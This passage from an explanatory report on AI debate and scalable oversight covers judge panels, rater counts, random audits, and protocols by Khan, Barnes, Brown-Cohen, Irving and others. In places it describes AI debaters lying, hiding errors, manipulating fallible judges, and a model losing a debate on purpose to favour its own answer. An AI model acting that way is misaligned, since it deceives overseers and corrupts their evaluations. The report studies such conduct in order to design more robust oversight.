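For the model panels, Carro and colleagues again assigned some judges a true starting belief and others a false one, with one group outnumbering the other by a single judge. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 95.5% of the time when the majority had started from a true belief, and 12.1% when it had started from a false one. The vote mostly matched the majority's assigned belief. Across both kinds of panel, voting after the debate was 53.8% accurate with three copies and 56.3% accurate with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger panels were not reliably more accurate when votes were weighted by confidence, either.

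The table shows what happened when model judges discussed the debate. The figures are the accuracy of individual judges, except in the second row, which gives the accuracy of the group.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
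| Three different judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven different judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Requiring judges to agree significantly reduced accuracy. Of 386 panels, 24 were correct before the discussion but not after, and 5 were correct only after it. About 16 panels failed to agree, and Carro and colleagues counted these as wrong, so deadlock may account for much of the drop.

The copies also tended to conform. During free discussion, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges with a true starting belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false starting belief adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, the first group gave up a correct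 answer 11.1% of the time, and the second adopted it 27.8% of the time.

In mixed panels of seven, discussion produced a statistically significant gain of six points, but half of it only made up for what the judges had lost during the debate. The mixed panels combined five different models, and Carro and colleagues gave the judges different personas, with assigned religions, political affiliations and other traits. They did not test these two changes separately, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. They also did not test voting in mixed panels.

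#### When discussion amplifies bias

Discussion can also make a panel more biased. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and a critic respond, encouraging the critic to disagree. The judge then reconsidered, for up to three rounds. To measure bias, they counted how often the verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers. They also lengthened one answer, claimed that most people preferred it, or asked the judge to reason first.

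Consistency fell sharply after the first exchange and did not recover. When DeepSeek-V3 was both judge and critic, the share of verdicts on MT-Bench that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. The critic's own bias seems to matter. A critic that invents objections might also lower consistency by changing verdicts at random, but consistency rose slightly when the critic was a model modified to ignore answer order. After three rounds with that critic, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself and 79.3% without debate.

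A different design resisted bias better. Several judges gave separate verdicts, and another model either chose one or wrote its own after reading them. Consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's. With four judges, order consistency for GPT-4o-mini rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a set of human-rated answers. Adding the model that ignored order as a judge made little difference, because the final model did not favour its verdicts.

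Laddha and colleagues found that debate among small models reduced accuracy in every configuration they tested. Collecting verdicts separately is therefore the safer default for similar models, though Carro and colleagues found that discussion can sometimes help mixed panels.

### How many human raters

Developers often collect three to five human ratings for each test item and keep the majority verdict. If 60% of people would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe only 64.8% of the time, by the same arithmetic as Condorcet's three judges. With eleven raters, the figure rises to 75.3%.

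The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of real ratings. Three to five raters per item were often too few to compare two models reproducibly, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with a good balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item. A score based on majority verdicts needs many items with a few raters each, while a score that reflects how much people disagree needs fewer items with more raters each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

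*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for the task of ranking systems. One rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. The two results are compatible. In a system's average score, the error from differences between raters shrinks with the total number of ratings, but the error from differences between documents shrinks only with the number of documents. A second rating of the same document therefore reduces the error less than a first rating of a new one.

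This reasoning assumes that each rating has its own independent error, but a strict rater is strict on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), allowing for such habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. An organiser who gives thousands of items to the same few people will get many ratings without averaging out those people's habits.

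More raters can't correct a bias they all share, and the usual reliability formula can hide it. *PainterBench* (2026), which has people rate drawings by AI models, starts from a correlation of 0.39 between two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing. Kohli's figure is also 0.39, by coincidence, but it measures the correlation between errors. With a correlation of 0.39 between ratings, the average of five ratings would reach the target reliability of 0.75. The researchers chose twelve because a pilot with 30 drawings could not rule out a lower correlation. Since creativity has no answer key, the formula treats whatever the raters agree on as the drawing's quality. If they all overvalued bright colours, brightly coloured drawings would score too high and the measured reliability would rise.

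### Errors that cancel

A panel's errors cancel when its members are wrong about different cases, or lean in opposite directions on the same case, so the members don't each have to be neutral. Three judges with tilts of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 would each favour one side when judging alone, but if their remaining errors are independent, their majority would pick each of two equal contestants almost exactly half the time.

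A panel of less accurate judges can be better than a panel of more accurate ones if its judges are more independent. Three independent judges who are each right 65% of the time reach 71.8% accuracy by majority vote, while judges who are each right 70% of the time but always agree stay at 70%, however many are added.

Different brand names and personas are poor evidence that judges make independent errors. An organiser can test for independence by giving the judges questions with known answers and checking which errors they share and whom those errors favour. Judges who err independently on one subject may still share errors on another, so the test questions need to resemble those in the contest.

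When the correct answers are unknown, the judges' agreement can't reveal a mistake they all make. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's judges are likely to accept the same false claims, and separately checks the panel's riskiest approvals against evidence. This check can correct a shared error because it uses information the judges didn't have.

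## Rules that limit a referee's power to tilt the result

An organiser who can't find an unbiased referee can still give the referee fewer decisions to make. For instance, a moderator who has to check every claim can't check one side's claims more than the other's. Similar rules exist for most of a referee's powers, but each rule has a drawback.

### Checking by lottery and by challenge

Checking every claim is practical only when checks are quick, as when a program compares a quotation with its source. If each check takes a person an hour, the moderator can check a random sample that includes the same share of each side's claims.

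The share must be large enough that lying does not pay. Suppose a false claim raises a debater's chance of winning by g if nobody checks it, and lowers it by c if a check exposes it. If the moderator checks a share q of the claims and every check is accurate, the lie changes the debater's chance of winning by an average of

(1 − q)g − qc.

This is zero or less when q(g + c) ≥ g, so lying does not pay if

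q ≥ g / (g + c).

For example, a lie might raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and being caught might cut it to 20%. Then g is 10 points and c is 30, and the moderator has to check 25% of claims. A lie that would decide the debate raises the chance from 50% to 100%, or cuts it to zero if caught, so g and c are both 50 points and the moderator has to check half. The moderator therefore has to check important claims more often than minor ones, but can check each kind at the same rate for both sides.

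*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives a more general condition that allows for checks that miss some lies. If a check catches only half of them, the moderator has to check twice as many claims. When c is three times g, a check that catches fewer than a quarter of lies can't deter lying even if the moderator checks every claim. Checks can also wrongly condemn true claims. If the checker makes this mistake 5% of the time, an honest debater who makes ten claims, each with a 25% chance of being checked, has a 12% chance of being falsely accused. A heavy penalty for lying makes a false accusation more damaging.

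Bańka and Chudziak also tried random checks on two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader made up to four checkable claims about each deal, such as whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager rarely approved a bad deal at any audit rate, even when it checked very little, so the experiment can't show whether the formula predicts when a model will lie. The risk manager also rejected borderline deals that came without checkable claims, and this rule may largely explain why it approved so few bad deals.

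*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that when an auditor has a limited budget, auditing every suspicious report at the same rate minimises the most that anyone can gain by lying. With unequal rates, a liar could choose the kind of report that the auditor checks least. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) reaches the same result when all accepted reports earn the same reward and risk the same penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) sets a separate audit rate for each kind of information, and finds that the best rates become hard to compute when people can cheat through overlapping kinds. A debater could do this by presenting the same false point as either a statistic or an anecdote.

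A moderator who runs the lottery could still cheat, so the draw should take place after the speeches and use random numbers that the moderator does not control.

Another option is to let the contestants choose what to check. For many years, professional tennis players could request electronic reviews of line calls until they had been wrong three times in a set. A debate could give each side two challenges and take one away only when the challenged claim turns out to be true. Both sides would have equal rights, but one could receive more corrections than the other, because a debater who faces ten blatant falsehoods could challenge all ten. However, challenges favour the side that is better at spotting errors, and somebody still has to rule on them. Checking claims picked by lottery can catch some of the falsehoods that the opponent misses.

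### Order and identity

If both debaters write each speech without seeing the other's, neither speaks first. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments because a judge in their earlier work had favoured the second speaker. A judge still has to read one speech before the other, so the researchers also prepared every debate in both orders. A model can judge both versions in separate conversations, but a person would remember the first version, so the organiser has to give the two orders to different people or assign the order at random.

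With simultaneous turns, every reply comes a round late, and nobody can answer what the opponent says in the last round. An organiser could ban new evidence from that round, but then the moderator would have to decide what counts as new.

Blinding the judge removes the effect of labels like those that changed the scores in Chae and colleagues' experiments. But an author's choices can still reveal their identity, as the models' choices of story ingredients often did in the same study. Ordinary prose contains many more clues, such as favourite words and layout habits.

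Rewriting all the answers in one style hides some of these clues, but it may also change what the answers say. An organiser can test the blinding by asking the judges to guess who wrote each answer. With two contestants, more than 60 correct guesses out of 100 would suggest that the blinding has not worked.

Blinding debaters to the judge's beliefs is also useful. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior beliefs but did not tell the debaters, so they could not tailor their arguments to a particular judge.

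### Choosing the judge and the questions

Parties to a commercial arbitration often choose their arbitrator from a strike list, from which each side removes the candidates it likes least. Suppose an organiser proposes five judges whose tilts towards contestant A are −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and lets each side strike two. A removes the two judges who favour B, B removes the two who favour A, and the neutral judge remains.

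When the two sides strike equal numbers of judges from a list until one is left, the median judge remains. This protects both sides from extreme judges but not from a biased list. If the tilts were −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the remaining judge would favour A by 0.2, enough for A to win 55% of matches against an equal opponent. The example assumes that both sides know every judge's tilt. With AI judges, a company that can afford thousands of trial verdicts will know more about the tilts than a small rival.

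Recusal removes judges with a known stake, such as graders from either contestant's model family. An organiser comparing the strongest models may then have to exclude the strongest graders. Using one grader from each side avoids this, but their biases may not cancel, since Awuni and colleagues found that some graders favour their own family more strongly than other graders do.

Fixing the questions and the rubric in advance stops the organiser from choosing them to suit the results. The organiser can commit to them without showing them to the contestants by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. After the contest, the organiser releases the text and anyone can confirm that it matches. The hash can't show that the questions were fair or that nobody leaked them. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, so the organiser needs a rule for faulty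 questions. For example, a reviewer who has not seen the results could decide which ones to remove.

### Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) combined several of these rules. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate, not the story.

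The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly because human judges in an earlier experiment had tended to stop too soon. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument and consultants, who argued alone, up to 300, so that judges read about as much in either protocol. A program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story's wording exactly. Model judges read each debate in both orders. When two different models debated, they also swapped answers and argued the question again, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

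| Judge | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made some debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model preferred. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one.

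Model judges were least accurate when debaters could not use verified quotations from the story and most accurate when debaters could use nothing else. The program checked every quotation, so no moderator could check one side more than the other. But it checked only that the words were in the story, so a debater could still quote them out of context or leave out the passage that mattered. The opponent could supply the missing passage but often failed to. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to, so deleting these might be safer than marking them.

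Khan and colleagues set the word limit to counter another bias. When they asked for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to the debaters who wrote more. They then asked for 100 words and rejected anything below 70 or above 150, which still let one debater write twice as much as the other.

In this experiment, judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished debate.

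#### What later experiments changed

Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. The later experiments without a hidden text had weaker results. Debate helped only some of Elasky and colleagues' judges, and the human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates reached 58%, well short of 88%.

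Khan and colleagues found people to be better judges than models, but Rahman and colleagues found an exception in their COVID-19 experiments. After debates, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

The comparison with consultancy may also overstate debate's advantage, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues let their consultants defend answers they had chosen themselves. Recchia and colleagues describe a stronger alternative, double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer but the advocates do not reply to each other. If double consultancy did as well as debate, the benefit would come from hearing both sides, and the rules for replies would matter less.

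### Reducing the judge's task to one claim

A judge who reads a whole debate can be swayed by any part of it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from late 2019 that tried to give the judge only one narrow dispute to decide. Human debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater dodged questions and kept steering the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument.

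In the new format, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to each other's arguments. Each debater could concede or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Choosing which objection to pursue was a new way to influence the result. Barnes and colleagues gave that choice to the dishonest debater, so that the format would have to work even when the choice went against the truth.

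Short claims are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters reinterpreted theirs when it suited them. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said later, so an opponent whose story has changed is likely to contradict the copy. An AI system is easy to copy this way, but with people a copy can only be approximated, for instance by using teams of two. In its research agenda, UK AISI notes that more recent human experiments have not used cross-examination and asks researchers to test whether its benefit can be replicated.

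#### One step of a long argument

The recursive format requires the honest debater to find the flaw at each level. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid this by having one side write out its whole argument. If an AI system drafts a long contract, for example, it also writes out its reasoning for why each passage is correct. The other side points to a step it says is wrong, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

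The drawback is the length of the argument. A system that wrote a large program would have to explain every part in steps that a person could check, including the parts that nobody disputes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of such a transcript a judge has to read. If one side writes out a calculation of a million simple logical steps, the other side needs only about 20 bits to say which step is wrong. The judge reads those bits and three more, which give the step's result and its two inputs. A calculation a thousand times longer adds only ten bits. No protocol can do much better, because the judge has to read at least about 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. It is not yet known whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

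#### Estimating the parts of an argument

In a shorter, recursive debate, a dishonest side can hide one error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors, so her opponent, Bob, knows that she is wrong but can't say which range contains a factor.

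In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob instead gives a probability that each claim is true, say 90% for each of the ten. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was, so hiding the error earns her very little. Since she can't find the factors either, she will probably choose a range that contains none, for which 90% was nearly right. If she divides that range into ten and hides the error again, Bob's estimates will be off by only about one percentage point.

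The same rule can defeat a true argument. Bob can express a little doubt about every step, which makes an argument that depends on every step look weak. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument's conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for every question. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which had defined this stability incorrectly. In its agenda, UK AISI lists the protocol as untested and asks for experiments with people.

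#### A guarantee for each question

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a simpler protocol that handles the same kinds of problem and gives a guarantee for each individual question. Suppose Alice claims that most of the published papers on a subject support her conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed paper by choosing one from the list at random, even if he doesn't know where the errors are. After 11 independent choices, he would have a 96% chance of finding one.

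If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one misdescribed paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses immediately. Each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

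If each paper's support is itself debated, and so on for three levels, the chance of catching Alice could be as low as 1 in 64, and the organiser would need about 190 repetitions to have a 95% chance of catching her. With 99 claims at each level, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask human judges questions.

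Repetition creates a problem when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge is wrong about 1% of claims, independently each time, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 repetitions. The organiser could not reject her at the first loss, and would have to test whether she lost more often than the judge's error rate would explain.

### Tolerating errors that nobody can locate

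In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to allow for a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may replace the judge's answers with any he likes on up to that share of questions. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements.

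The rule works because Bob could use his allowance to correct all the judge's real mistakes. If Alice can win only because of those mistakes, Bob can stop her. An argument that needs 1,000 claims to be true fails as soon as Bob overrules one of them. But if two thirds of papers support a conclusion and Bob overrules the judge on 5% of the papers, at least 61% still support it.

Deciding which questions the share refers to is difficult. Suppose ε is 5% of a pool of a million questions, and the debate depends on 99 of them. Bob can then overrule 50,000 answers, including all 99. Measuring ε on the questions that come up in debates would prevent this, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, on which people could be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

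Bob also has to commit to his choices in advance, or he could decide what to overrule after seeing where the debate was going. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question separately. The organiser can test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not overrule too many. But the copy may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar assumption to remove the need for a second debater. They object that debate requires two equally capable systems, one of which is honest. If a small share ε of wrong human answers can't change the result of a calculation, a judge can verify a single system's work by checking a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. The judge then can't favor one debater over another, but the method works only for problems that can tolerate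 such errors.

#### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving suggested two methods. When a larger team with more time and expertise can give more accurate answers, developers can compare these with ordinary judgments to get some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second method was not ideal.

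The objection still applies to the second method, which finds the strictest setting that is practical for developers, because nothing ensures that this setting allows for as many errors as people make. The first method is better, but experts may share the errors of ordinary judges, as the panels of AI models did. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, added that people make more mistakes when they are tired or being manipulated. A debater might therefore be able to raise the error rate above the ε that the organiser measured.

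### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose an organiser wants to know which of two models, X and Y, is more often right on questions that the judges can't answer unaided. Both models answer every question, and the organiser holds debates only where their answers differ. The table lists the rules for these debates.

| Rule | Tilt it removes or reduces | Tilt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Draw questions at random from a pool that neither developer has seen, and publish a hash of the questions and rubric, along with the number of debates | Choosing questions, criteria or a stopping point to suit one side | The pool may suit one model's strengths |
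| Accept one version of each model and publish every result | Publishing the best of many attempts | One developer may have tested more versions privately |
| Exclude graders from both families, then let each side strike names from a list of judges | Favouritism and extreme judges | Biases that all the listed judges share |
| Hold two debates on each question, with the models exchanging answers for the second | Skill at persuasion | A model may recognise its own answer and argue badly for its rival's |
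| Use three simultaneous rounds with equal word limits | Speaking order, most differences in length, and control over when to stop | Some correct answers need a longer explanation |
| Verify every quotation, check the same share of each side's other claims by lottery, and give each side two challenges | Selective checking | Checkers make mistakes, and quotations can mislead |
| Remove names, use one format and collect verdicts in both orders | The effects of labels, layout and position | Wording may reveal the author |
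| Have three judges vote separately | Pressure to conform, and some individual biases | Errors that the judges share |
| Include questions with known answers, without telling the judges which they are | None directly, but it can reveal the tilts that remain | Small tilts, and tilts that affect only the other questions |

Having the models swap answers and debate again separates being right from being persuasive. Suppose X's answers win 80% of verdicts when X argues for them and 60% when Y does. These rates are 1.39 and 0.41 in log-odds, so the swap-test formula gives X's answers a lead of 0.90 and X an advantage of 0.49 as an advocate. With equally skilled advocates, X's answers would win about 71% of the time. The organiser should use fresh copies of each model and not tell them which model gave which answer, since a model that knew could lose the second debate on purpose to help its own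 original answer.

The lottery can start with a 25% chance of a check. At that rate, a lie that gains 10 points if unchecked and loses 30 if exposed breaks even on average. The organiser can adjust the rate after a trial that compares how often debaters win when the judge sees their false claims marked as false with how often they win when those claims are unmarked.

With 400 disagreements, the protocol requires 800 debates and 4,800 verdicts. The 12 verdicts on each question are not independent, so the margin of error depends mainly on the number of questions and could be as large as five percentage points. If 100 of the questions have known answers, the margin on those could be ten points. The protocol could therefore miss a tilt worth five extra wins in a hundred, like the one in the formula for a judge's verdicts.
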